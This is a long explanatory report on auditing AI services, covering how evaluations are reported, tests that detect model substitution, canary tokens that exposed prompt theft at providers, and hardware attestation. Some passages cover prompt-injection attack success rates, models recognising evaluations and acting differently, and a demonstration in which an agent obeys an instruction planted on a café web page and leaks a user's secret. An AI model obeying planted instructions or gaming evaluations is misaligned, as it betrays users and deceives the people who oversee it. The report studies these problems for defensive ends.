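Testing a model with safeguards on is testing a different system from the model alone. The Sonnet 4.6 document reports results both ways for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads for its user. When the model was operating a computer in its extended-thinking mode, safeguards cut the success rate of single attacks from 12.0% to 8.0%. When attackers had 200 attempts at each goal, they reached 42.9% of goals at least once without safeguards and 50.0% with them. Saying that safeguards reduce the risk would therefore oversimplify the results. The results also don't establish that safeguards backfire under repeated attacks, because the two percentages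 would fit six and seven successes out of 14 goals, in which case the difference is a single goal.

A correct measurement can mislead readers who don't know what was tested. Google DeepMind tuned attacks against Gemini 2.0, where they succeeded 92% of the time, then tried them on Gemini 2.5, where they succeeded 18% of the time. When the researchers tuned new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the attacks succeeded 94.6% of the time in one setting without external defences. Google DeepMind's report makes clear that the 18% figure applies to the old attacks. If the company had published only the first comparison, most readers would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was much more resistant to attacks.

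Samadi's article is a close reading of a few documents, some of them among the more careful ones, so it can't establish how common these problems are. Two larger surveys come closer to doing so.

### What evaluation reports leave out

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, reviewed 25 papers to work out what a reader needs in order to interpret an evaluation. They want evaluators to state their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout, and to report six kinds of context:

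- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated and for what purpose
- how they did it
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- how someone selected and paid them, and any conflicts of interest
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can get errors corrected

They then scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a thorough one. The reports scored fairly well on what the evaluators tested (1.25 on average) and how (1.15), but poorly on access and resources (0.35) and worst on selection, pay and conflicts of interest (0.15). Only seven of the 20 gave any details of the evaluators' access or resources. None stated what would make its findings out of date, such as further training of the model. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report that disclosed and justified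 a lack of outside review would get full marks for that item.

Rules did little to fill these gaps. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, company policies and other governance frameworks, and only two required or recommended reporting what access the auditors had. Both samples are now fairly old for this field.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) took a broader but shallower approach, combining published results from many sources into one database covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was nothing to compare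 it with.

Few results have more than one source, and those that do are often inconsistent and poorly documented. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Where both the developer and an outsider had reported a result, outsiders had recorded an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and developers had recorded none.

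These figures probably overstate how secretive the field is. A setting may be missing from the database because the import process did not capture it, even if an evaluator published it in an appendix. The 5% threshold also ignores sampling error, so some of the disagreements may be due to chance. But a leaderboard, like the database, gives readers little more than a score. For the invented assistant, a reader would see "3.0%" without knowing whether the group sent each request once or 200 times.

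### When the score becomes the target

Better documentation won't help much if the test has stopped measuring what it used to. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a summer 2026 essay by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, applies the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that once people know how they are assessed, they work towards the measure and neglect the goal behind it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran until the test was over. An AI developer could do something similar on purpose. It could also happen by accident, as when parts of several standard benchmarks ended up in GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI disclosed.

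If the outside group publishes its 1,000 requests, the provider can train the assistant to refuse exactly those. The measured rate might then fall from 3.0% to 0.1%, even though the assistant still answers reworded versions as often as before.

A model's weights normally stay fixed during an evaluation, so the essay goes too far when it claims that models learn from an evaluation while it is under way. Models adapt in this way when a developer feeds results or similar tasks back into training. But the underlying worry doesn't depend on that claim. The essay also points to direct evidence that leading models can recognise when someone is evaluating them, and a model could then behave differently without any further training.

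Gasser and colleagues think that all metrics become less reliable under enough pressure, so oversight bodies should expect this and learn from it. They would give every major evaluation framework a sunset clause, so that its benchmarks lapse unless someone shows that they still work. They also recommend using several measures, chosen so that improving one tends to worsen another. For the assistant, these could be the rate of harmful answers, the rate at which it refuses harmless requests, and the success rate of someone who keeps trying. A provider could lower the first rate by refusing nearly everything, but this would raise the second. They think a single combined score hides such trade-offs and makes people overconfident.

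### What a short summary has to keep

One objection is that hardly anyone will read three metrics and six kinds of context. Experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said that policymakers lack time and technical background and read evaluation reports only at a high level. All the policy specialists interviewed by Reuel, Chim and colleagues wanted clear takeaways. Even Gasser and colleagues find the demand for simple scores understandable, since regulators need thresholds and buyers want to compare products.

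This reply is largely right, because if evaluators don't write the short version, a press office or a journalist will, probably with less care. Samadi also accepts that public documents have to leave out detail, and asks only that they keep enough for readers to trace a claim back to the test behind it.

The default view of the *Evaluation Cards* website gives each benchmark a plain-language note on what it measures, its main caveat and its intended use. It shows a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented" where technical readers would see a list of missing settings. It gives no grades or pass marks.

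ISED Canada sets a minimum for what evaluators should report: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and settings, the limits and uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. It also says to withhold working jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions), which attackers could use, and whole test sets, which developers could train on. Evaluators can instead describe how they built the test, and share sensitive details with the developer or with trusted government bodies.

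Withholding material makes a result harder to check, so the claim it supports should be more limited. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose this as a rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Researchers who could not share their materials even in confidence could still mention a result as context, but could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. An easier option for the outside group is to publish a hash that commits it to its full list of requests, keep most of the requests private and let an independent reviewer inspect them.

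A summary of the invented test could then read: "On 4 May, the assistant answered 30 of 1,000 harmful requests that we wrote and sent once each (3.0%, likely range 2.1% to 4.3%). We did not test repeated attempts, and we don't know how closely our requests resemble real misuse. A signed record identifies the version we tested. The provider did not pay us." If the provider decides to keep the service open, a separate sentence should attribute that decision to the provider by name.

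## What can be learned by testing the service from outside?

Without the provider's help, a customer with an ordinary account can investigate which model is answering and whether anyone reads or keeps the prompts. Identifying the model requires statistics, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Copying a prompt leaves no trace in the answer, so the customer has to plant bait in the prompts to detect it.

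### Asking the model, or judging its style

The simplest way to test which model a service runs is to ask it. Cai and colleagues put questions such as "Who are you?" to four open models, 500 times each, at full precision and at 8 bits. At best, the models named their family and developer. When asked about their size or precision, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time, and often refused to answer or made up a figure. A hidden instruction to claim a different name made the test much less accurate, though some models occasionally contradicted the instruction.

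Models have habits of wording that a second model can learn to recognise. Earlier researchers reported that such a classifier was right about 98% of the time in telling different models apart, and about 80% of the time for larger and smaller models from the same series. Cai and colleagues used the same approach to compare full-precision models with their 8-bit versions, training on 10,000 answers from each version and testing on 1,000 from each. Across 32 comparisons, accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.65%. With 2,000 test answers, guessing would score 50%, give or take about 2.2 points, so the classifiers had apparently learned nothing. An auditor could use this method to catch a provider that passes off one company's model as another's, but not one that halves its memory use by serving Llama-3.1-405B at 8 bits.

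### Comparing the service with a trusted copy

A more sensitive approach is a two-sample test. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the advertised model, with known weights and settings, and sends the same prompts to the copy and the service. Individual answers will differ even if the service runs the model as advertised, so the auditor tests whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same probability distribution.

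One way to measure the gap is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let P be the distribution of answers from the trusted copy and Q the distribution from the service. Let x and x′ be two independent answers from P, and y and y′ two from Q. A function k scores how similar two answers are, and E means the average over many draws:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

This is the average similarity between two answers from the copy, plus the average similarity between two answers from the service, minus twice the average similarity between an answer from the copy and one from the service. If the copy and the service behave identically, the result is zero.

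Suppose the prompt is "Name a colour, in one word". The copy returns "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, while the service returns each half the time. Let k be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Two answers from the copy match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two from the service with probability 0.5, and one from each with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. So MMD² = 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

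The auditor has only samples, and two samples from the same model will nearly always differ a little. A permutation test shows how much difference to expect from chance. The auditor mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two groups, recalculates the MMD, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the original. If it is below a chosen level, usually 5%, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the two sources are the same.

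Suppose the auditor collects ten answers from each side, and the copy says "red" eight times and the service five times. About 35% of shuffles would produce a gap at least this large, so the auditor has learned very little. If the counts were 80 out of 100 and 50 out of 100, fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

For longer answers, Cai and colleagues let k count the positions at which two answers have the same token. This is quick to calculate, but it can miss differences in how words are combined. If the copy answers "red car" and "blue bus" equally often, and the service answers "red bus" and "blue car" equally often, the MMD is zero, because each word is as common in each position for the service as for the copy. The score can also change greatly because of a trivial difference, such as an extra word at the start that shifts all the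 others by one position.

### Lower precision and partial substitution

Cai and colleagues tested the method on Llama models, comparing full-precision versions with 8-bit ones. They used 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia in several languages, limited answers to 50 tokens, and ran 100 simulated audits for each comparison. They report the test's power, the share of audits that correctly detect a substitution.

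For the smaller models, the test's power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, even when every answer came from the 8-bit version. A test with a 5% threshold flags about 5% of services running the unaltered model by chance, so a power of 0.05 is no better than flagging services at random. The test did better on larger models, but it lost power when only some of the answers came from the altered version.

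A substitute is much harder to detect when it handles only some of the requests. If a share s of requests goes to the substitute, the gap between the distributions is proportional to s, and MMD² is proportional to s². In the colour example, if one request in five goes to the substitute, the service says "red" 74% of the time, and MMD² falls from 0.18 to 0.0072. According to a standard formula for comparing two percentages, detecting the difference four times out of five takes about 36 answers from each side if every request goes to the substitute, 770 if one in five does, and 2,900 if one in ten does.

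Low power also makes accusations less reliable. Suppose an auditor tests 100 services, ten of which are cheating, with a power of 0.2 and a 5% false alarm rate. On average, the test will flag two of the cheating services and four or five of the 90 honest ones, so most of the flagged services will be honest. Repeating the test on flagged services with new prompts helps a lot, because an honest service would fail both tests by chance only about once in 400 times.

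Some services return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. These give testers much more information than the text alone, and Cai and colleagues found that tests based on them offer stronger guarantees. In March 2025, seven of the 11 providers they surveyed returned at least some log probabilities, and four, including Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock, returned none. Several large providers had also removed or restricted a related feature after researchers showed it could be used to reconstruct a model's full output probabilities. That was a reasonable way to protect their models, but it reduced what outsiders could check.

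### One answer per prompt

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs only one answer from the service for each prompt. The auditor can send ordinary questions like those customers ask, so the audit doesn't stand out from other traffic. Most of the answers come from the trusted copy, which the auditor pays to run many times on each prompt.

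The auditor first scores each answer. For each token, the auditor looks up where the trusted copy would have ranked it among the possible next tokens, with 1 being the most likely, and averages the logarithms of these ranks. An answer made up entirely of the copy's top choices scores zero, and answers with less likely tokens score higher. Zhu and colleagues compared five candidate scores in 500 simulated trials and chose this one because it was the best at distinguishing models.

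The auditor then finds where the service's answer falls among the copy's m answers to the same prompt:

r = (number of the copy's answers with a lower score + U × number with the same score) / m

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties fairly. If 62 of the copy's 100 answers score lower, four tie, and U is 0.5, then r is 0.64.

One such value means nothing by itself. But if the service runs the same model as the copy, its answers are equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so over many prompts the values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the service's answers are consistently odder than the copy's, the values bunch up near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread. With n values sorted from smallest to largest, it is

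ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

For the four values 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, which are spread fairly evenly, ω² is about 0.02. For 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, it is about 0.61, which is large enough to fail the test at the 5% level even with only four prompts.

Zhu and colleagues tested four kinds of change: lower precision, hidden instructions that weaken a model's safety training, further training, and replacement with a different model. They set the false alarm rate at 5%. With the same number of paid queries, their test had more power than MMD and a simpler baseline in every setting. It also performed better when only some of the answers came from the altered model. On five models served by commercial providers, its results closely matched those of the other methods.

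These results are consistent with the poor ones for MMD. Zhu and colleagues' leading example is a 9-billion-weight Gemma model reduced to 4-bit precision, a much cruder change than the reduction to 8 bits that MMD failed to detect.

A failed test shows that the service behaves differently from the copy, but not why. The provider may have substituted a cheaper model or added a hidden instruction, or it may be honest and using a slightly different sampling setting. An auditor should therefore ask the provider about its configuration before alleging fraud.

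### Where the trusted copy comes from

Both tests assume that the auditor has a faithful copy of the model. For open models, the main obstacle is money, because the largest ones need expensive hardware. If the auditor rents a copy from another company instead, the result is reliable only if that company is honest about which model it is running.

For closed models, the best available reference is usually the developer's own service. A customer can compare a reseller's service with it, as Wu and colleagues did for token counts, but the comparison can't show whether the developer is serving the model it advertises. If the developer switched to a cheaper version everywhere, the reseller's service and the official one would still match. An outsider could save answers from the official service and compare them with later ones. This might reveal a change, but it would not show which version, if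 either, was the advertised one.

A test also covers only the prompts it uses and the time at which it runs. An auditor comparing answers to ordinary questions could easily have missed the altered model at Prime Intellect. A few harmful requests would have exposed it if the auditor had sent them while the altered model was running. Re-running a particular answer on known weights is a different kind of check and can require more cooperation from the provider.

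### Bait in the prompts

An outsider can plant canary tokens to learn what happened to a question, which comparing answers cannot show. These tokens are unique secrets with no legitimate use, so any use of one shows that someone or something has read it.

A canary can be an unpublished web link, whose server records the time of any visit and the visitor's address, or a login key for an empty cloud account, which records every attempt to use the key. The tester puts each canary in exactly one prompt, sends that prompt to one provider, and keeps a list of which canary went where. If anything visits the link or tries the key, the tester can look up which prompt leaked.

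In November 2026 Moore, chief research officer at the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, published the results of a large test of this kind. Between July and November, Dragos sent about two million prompts, each with its own links and credentials, to widely used AI services. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), attackers had stolen data from inside three providers, the earliest breach had begun in mid-July, and none of the three knew until the researchers told them. Dragos did not name the providers. The attackers almost certainly took real customers' requests too, since the providers processed these alongside the test prompts.

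In the largest breach, Dragos had sent requests containing a couple of hundred keys for Amazon's cloud service during a few short periods in late October, and the thief got every request. The provider had rejected some of them before any model ran, so the thief was probably copying traffic as it arrived. In some cases, someone was testing the keys within hours, searching for more credentials and trying to create new users. One attacker seems to have been inside two of the providers at once, since one rented server used secrets from both.

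Other leaks happened without a break-in. On a marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest seller, some sellers switched on logging and collected whatever came through. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand. The same person tested a key that had reached the marketplace through another routing service, which was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling customers. That service has since told Dragos that it stopped. The researchers also traced about 2,000 routes. They found several hundred systems they couldn't identify and one seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

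A Chinese AI lab, also unnamed, visited the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. It did so for about two-thirds of the requests marked as ZDR or "no data collection". The same visitor also opened links in prompts sent to American companies that host the lab's models, so choosing an American host didn't keep the data from the lab.

### What an alarm proves

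A triggered canary is strong evidence that a prompt was exposed, because the key appeared in only one request and nobody could plausibly guess it. But it doesn't always show that the provider broke a ZDR promise, which covers only storage. Some of the stolen requests were marked ZDR, but an intruder can copy a request as it arrives, even if the provider never stores it.

The delay before someone opens a secret link planted in a prompt can help distinguish storage from theft in transit. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy. One large American provider was still visiting a link more than two months after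 a single request to its search service, so the link was stored somewhere, though the rest of the prompt may not have been.

An alarm also doesn't show whether a person or software triggered it. Someone who types in stolen passwords by hand clearly has bad intentions, but an automatic visit to a link could come from a thief, a web crawler or a security scanner.

The last explanation came from MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (anoni.net community, 2026) summarises its notice of 24 November. MiniMax said that a security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including requests that OpenRouter had listed as ZDR, saved them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. It said that it had switched the system off on the routes it had confirmed, deleted the links, and found no sign of prompts or answers reaching third parties apart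 from the visits to the links. The explanation is plausible, but a link is part of the customer's request, and some private links give access to whatever they point to, so keeping links in a log is hard to reconcile with zero retention, whatever the motive. MiniMax was answering OpenRouter's report, and Dragos hasn't named its Chinese lab, so treating the two as the same case would be a guess.

### What silence proves

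If no canary goes off, the tester has learned much less. An alarm requires someone to copy the prompt and then someone or something to use the bait. Let c be the probability that any given request is copied and u the probability that a copied canary is used. If requests are independent, the chance of at least one alarm after n prompts is

1 − (1 − cu)ⁿ

Suppose a provider promises not to keep requests but secretly keeps one in 1,000 for debugging. A customer can plant canaries, which are requests that trigger an alarm if their contents are later used. If one in ten of the canaries the provider keeps is eventually used, a customer who plants 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of an alarm, and would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. If the copies sit in a log that nobody opens, no number of canaries will reveal them, although the provider is still breaking its promise.

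Real leaks are also unlikely to affect each request independently. In the largest breach, Dragos lost every request from a few short periods, so a customer who had sent thousands of canaries the month before might have seen nothing. Clean results are still useful evidence, especially about careless thieves and automatic crawlers, but the tests need repeating and can't establish that a provider stores nothing. Hardware guarantees are meant to address that claim more directly.

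Customers can repeat the method on the services they use, so it meets the standard of independent verifiability. They can't repeat the findings about the three breached providers, because they don't know which providers to test. The providers' disclosures give those findings some support. In *Security event* (2026), Together AI told customers about an incident involving some of the prompts they had sent in June and July. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that the company had, with authorisation, saved samples of requests to three models in a private repository during software testing. An AI coding agent then published a credential that opened the repository, and an intruder downloaded the samples. The samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

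### How the ZDR label was withdrawn

OpenRouter responded on 22 November by removing three providers from its platform, withdrawing ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model) and notifying all customers who might have been affected. The findings did not show any breach of OpenRouter itself. Some endpoints lost ZDR eligibility only as a precaution, so the loss doesn't mean that a canary was triggered there.

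According to anoni.net, customers can restrict their requests to endpoints labeled ZDR, and can separately exclude providers that may collect data. Switching off training in the account settings only avoids providers that train on prompts, and others may still store them. A customer who chose the ZDR setting was therefore relying on OpenRouter's list, which until November 22 included providers that the researchers had flagged.

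By 1 December, OpenRouter had not publicly named the three providers it removed. Miller, citing a social media post, says they were "apparently" Atlas Cloud, GMICloud and Phala. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers who had used MiniMax M3, M2.7 or M3.1 Flash on its platform to treat any confidential information they had sent as already leaked, and to revoke any exposed keys and passwords.

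Phala is the most surprising name on Miller's list, because it runs models only inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), parts of a processor that are isolated from the machine's operator and can sign a report of what they loaded. It has published a preliminary incident report, which OpenRouter links to. Its removal, if Miller is right, would not by itself show that the hardware failed, since an attestation identifies the running code, which may have a flaw. NEAR AI, which also sells attested inference, had such a flaw. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that an intruder exploited a vulnerability in SGLang, the open-source program that ran its models, and could have observed users' requests on one server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode.

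OpenRouter is adapting the Dragos method to run its own checks continuously, and is tracing network paths to find providers that forward requests to third parties. It will require "appropriate assurances and validation" before it restores the ZDR label to an endpoint, but it has not said what would be enough. A single canary alarm can justify removing the label, but passing the test is weak grounds for restoring it, because a provider with a forgotten log could pass for months.

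## How does hardware attestation show which software and model are running?

Canaries cannot prove that a provider keeps no prompts, but hardware attestation can give the customer evidence about this before they send anything. A chip in the provider's server signs a statement that identifies the software that will receive the prompt. If that software cannot store prompts or pass them on, the customer has a reason to believe the ZDR promise without relying on the provider's honesty. Attestation can also identify the model's exact weights, which statistical tests often can't.

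### What a trusted execution environment does

On an ordinary cloud server, whoever runs the machine can read its memory. Several customers usually share one computer, each with their own virtual machine, and the hypervisor (the program that manages the virtual machines) can read the memory of all of them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the processor encrypts the TEE's memory and keeps out other software, even the operating system and the hypervisor. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine this way, and engineers call the result a confidential virtual machine.

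Isolation alone does little for a remote customer, because the isolated program could be anything. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, note that software in a confidential virtual machine can still use the network and write to disk. Isolation would not stop a program from sending every prompt to the provider's marketing department, so the customer also needs to know which program is running.

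### One attestation, step by step

Suppose the law firm wants to send its contract to a model running in a confidential virtual machine. The attestation process begins when the server starts, before the firm connects.

Each layer of software hashes the next one before starting it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, a small program that loads the operating system, and then starts it. The bootloader hashes the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can do the same for an application. The machine keeps a running value m, which software can change only by this rule:

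m′ = H(m ‖ H(component))

If m starts at zero and the machine loads a bootloader B, a kernel K and an application A, the values are

m₁ = H(0 ‖ H(B)), m₂ = H(m₁ ‖ H(K)), m₃ = H(m₂ ‖ H(A))

If someone swaps in an altered kernel, the bootloader records that kernel's hash before running it, so m₂ differs from the expected value. The altered kernel can add more entries, but it can't erase its own. Bringing m back to the expected value would require finding an input that hashes to one particular result, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. Real systems keep several such values. Intel's TDX has one for the virtual machine's initial contents and four more for what loads later.

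The rest happens when the firm connects:

1. Software inside the TEE creates a pair of encryption keys. The private key never leaves the protected memory.
2. The firm's software sends a nonce.
3. The chip signs the software hash, the nonce and the public encryption key together.
4. The firm's software follows a chain of certificates from the chip's signing key up to a key that the chip's maker has published.
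5. It checks that the nonce is its own and compares the software hash with the reference value, the hash it expects for approved software. It should also check that debugging is off, since a debugging mode can let the operator look inside, and that the chip has its security updates.
6. If everything matches, it encrypts the contract with the public key from the report.

The certificate chain rules out forged reports, and the nonce rules out old ones. The encryption key is meant to stop the provider from passing on a genuine report from a machine running the claimed software while a different machine receives the contract.

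If all the checks pass, the firm has good evidence that a genuine TEE started with the approved software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* adds that the strength of this evidence depends on the particular TEE, how current the list of approved hashes is, and the chip maker's systems.

### Adding the graphics processor and the weights

The attestation report described so far covers only the main processor, but most of a large model's computation runs on graphics processors (GPUs). Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode and can sign their own attestation reports. The main processor's virtual machine checks the GPU and then treats it as part of the protected area.

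The weights need a separate step because they are usually too large to build into the software that the server starts from. Shiina and colleagues' prototype, CORDE, ran Qwen3-32B on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. The model's 32 billion weights take up about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each. CORDE's programs run in containers, which package a program with everything it needs. The attestation covers the hash of each container image, the command that starts the container and the storage it can reach. The command matters because it can determine whether a program keeps a log.

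The container image also contains the expected hashes of the model's weights, its configuration and its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. When the machine starts, a loader downloads these files, hashes them and compares the results with the expected hashes. The inference server, the program that runs the model, loads the weights only if the hashes match. If the provider changes a single weight, the loader rejects the file. If the provider also edits the expected hashes to match, the hash of the container image changes and the customer's check fails. This works for closed models too, because the customer doesn't need to see the weights. But customers can't tell what a closed model's hash refers to until someone trustworthy connects it to a name or to published test results.

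CORDE handles the GPU similarly. Code inside the attested image checks the GPU's report, and the inference server doesn't start until that check succeeds. Users never examine the GPU's evidence themselves, so they depend on the checking code being correct.

Attestation software often contains mistakes. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) describes how Kang's group audited six TEE-based inference systems and found nine recurring types of failure. In some cases, verification passed even though the model was the wrong one or nobody had checked the generation settings. In others, there was no evidence that the processor and the GPU had taken part in the same computation. In these examples, the software had omitted part of the chain of evidence, and the hardware was not at fault.

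Another way to tie weights to hardware is to keep them encrypted and give the key only to an attested machine. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, has published an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a key broker sends the machine a single-use challenge, checks its evidence, and releases the key only if the machine meets conditions signed by the model's builder. OPAQUE reports running the exchange on Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, but the public demonstration uses made-up evidence and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU. The scheme mainly protects the builder from customers copying the weights. It gives users less assurance about which model is running, because a machine that has received the key could still answer with another model unless its attested software prevents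 it.

### Passport and background check at Cohere

The AI company Cohere sells an encrypted deployment of its models that uses both arrangements in RFC 9334, depending on the processor. In each case, the customer runs a program called the Cohere proxy, which checks the deployment before sending any data. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes both cases.

On AMD machines, the deployment undergoes a background check, in which the proxy sends a nonce, receives the raw evidence and appraises most of it on the customer's own computer. For the GPU, it uses an Nvidia service to compare the GPU's hashes with Nvidia's signed reference values. The proxy sends a new nonce each time it fetches the encryption key, so the evidence is fresh.

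On Intel machines, the deployment sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, a service run by Intel, and gets back a signed token that is valid for a few minutes. It gives this token to the proxy, which checks Intel's signature, the policy that Intel applied and the encryption key.

The background check relies less on outsiders, since Nvidia is the only external verifier. With the passport, the chip's maker also judges the evidence from the chip. For customers who worry about this, Intel can supply proof that the token service ran unmodified code inside Intel TEEs. That proof would help against a rogue employee or an intruder at Intel, but it would not help a customer who distrusts Intel.

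Both paths compare the evidence with reference values that Cohere publishes as signed releases, and a public log records the signatures. Cohere also describes the code as open source and reproducibly built, so an outsider can rebuild it and see whether the hashes match. A provider can do little more to make its reference values checkable.

Cohere concludes that customers do not have to trust its word that the right code is running. This is true for a customer who verifies this themselves or relies on someone else who has. But the proxy is Cohere's own program, so a customer who installs it without examining it is relying on Cohere's software to check Cohere's servers. Cohere's app also shows a verification badge on each encrypted deployment, but a customer who looks only at the badge still has to trust Cohere.

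### When data has to leave the protected machine

An AI agent cannot search the web without sending data out of the TEE, and providers need some information to investigate faults and abuse. Shiina and colleagues built CORDE around a rule they call "confine or declare". User data stays inside the TEE by default. Before any of it goes to the provider or a third party, the system must record the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log the user can read.

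In a demonstration of CORDE, a user tells an agent a secret and asks it not to share the secret with outside services. Later the user asks for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains a planted instruction to send the secret to another address, and the agent obeys, then replies to the user with only the opening hours. CORDE doesn't prevent this, but the log contains the outgoing request, including the secret, so the user can find out what happened.

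The log must also be protected from the provider, which runs it. It sits in a second TEE, numbers each user's records consecutively and signs the latest number along with the user's nonce. If the latest number is 40 and record 17 is missing, the user's software detects the gap. The provider could also run two logs, writing the disclosures to one and showing users the other. To prevent this, the inference service reports the public key of the log it writes to, and users accept only records that trace back to the same key.

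The average time rose only slightly, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, across 723 tasks that required frequent calls to outside services. All 13,402 tool requests counted independently on the receiving side matched a record in the log.

Users still delegate much of the verification. They rely on the GPU check and on a reading of the code, either their own or an auditor's. The researchers' automatic checker inspected about 42,000 low-level program statements, but it did not examine vLLM, the large open-source program that runs the model, so users have to trust that vLLM keeps customers' requests apart and sends nothing out. Users also need a source for the correct reference values, which Shiina and colleagues leave outside their design. A provider could also record a disclosure in encrypted form that only it can read. The researchers assume that providers will avoid this because the unreadable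 record would look suspicious, which seems reasonable for a company with a reputation to lose but less so for an unknown one.

### Apple's public log

Shiina and colleagues cite Apple's Private Cloud Compute as an example of how to publish reference values. Its servers handle Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Under the design Apple published in 2024, Apple records the hash of every production release in a public log that it can add to but not change. An iPhone encrypts a request only to servers whose attested software is listed in the log. Apple also publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it.

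The log makes it hard to target one person, because a special version installed on a few servers has to appear where anyone can see it. Without the log, Apple, or a government pressuring Apple, could install such a version and quietly approve its hash. However, a log's operator might show different histories to different readers or present an old copy as current. Readers can catch this by comparing what they see, or by relying on independent witnesses to do so.

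In 2024, the service ran on Apple's own chips. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new Siri uses a custom version of Google's Gemini model and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. It also reports that Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said user data is never stored. For requests that run on those GPUs, users now depend on Nvidia's hardware as well as Apple's. They can check Federighi's statement only as far as the attestation and the log cover the machines involved.

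Apple also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over the system that provisions these servers, and the resulting accountant's report, called a SOC 3 report, is public. The examination complements the log because it tested whether the controls worked throughout a period, which a software hash can't show. This outside check is useful because Apple designs the software, runs the service and keeps the log, so fewer independent parties are involved than at Cohere.

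Outsiders do study Private Cloud Compute. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a researcher received $150,000 for finding a flaw in it. This suggests that the design is open to outside scrutiny, but it also shows that publishing software doesn't remove its flaws.

### Proving that the software cannot store prompts

An attestation identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. Reviewers can read the code, but they miss things. Kang and colleagues try to replace part of that reading with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property in every run that the proof covers. If the proof is about the exact program that the chip identifies, it gives the customer a much stronger reason than a contract does to believe a promise of zero data retention (ZDR). According to Kang, the software company Notion has disclosed that its supplier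 Fireworks AI retained data despite a contractual promise not to.

Kang presents two designs. The first, Verity, is an inference service written so that its behavior can be proved. It runs Qwen3-0.6B, and the proofs establish that a successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and is returned only through the requesting customer's encrypted channel. This covers a type of leak that ordinary memory checks miss. A model stores intermediate results while it writes an answer, and if the software reuses that memory carelessly, traces of one customer's medical question could affect another customer's answer without the program accessing a forbidden address.

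The second, Bastion, uses an existing program, llama2.c, without modifying it. The proof shows that the compiled program cannot create, change or delete files, and that it can write output only to one private channel. It holds for any weights in the Llama-2-7B format, so the provider can retrain the model without a new proof. Bastion's guarantee is narrower than Verity's. It doesn't establish that the answers are correct, and the program that reads them from the private channel could still store them unless a separate proof rules that out.

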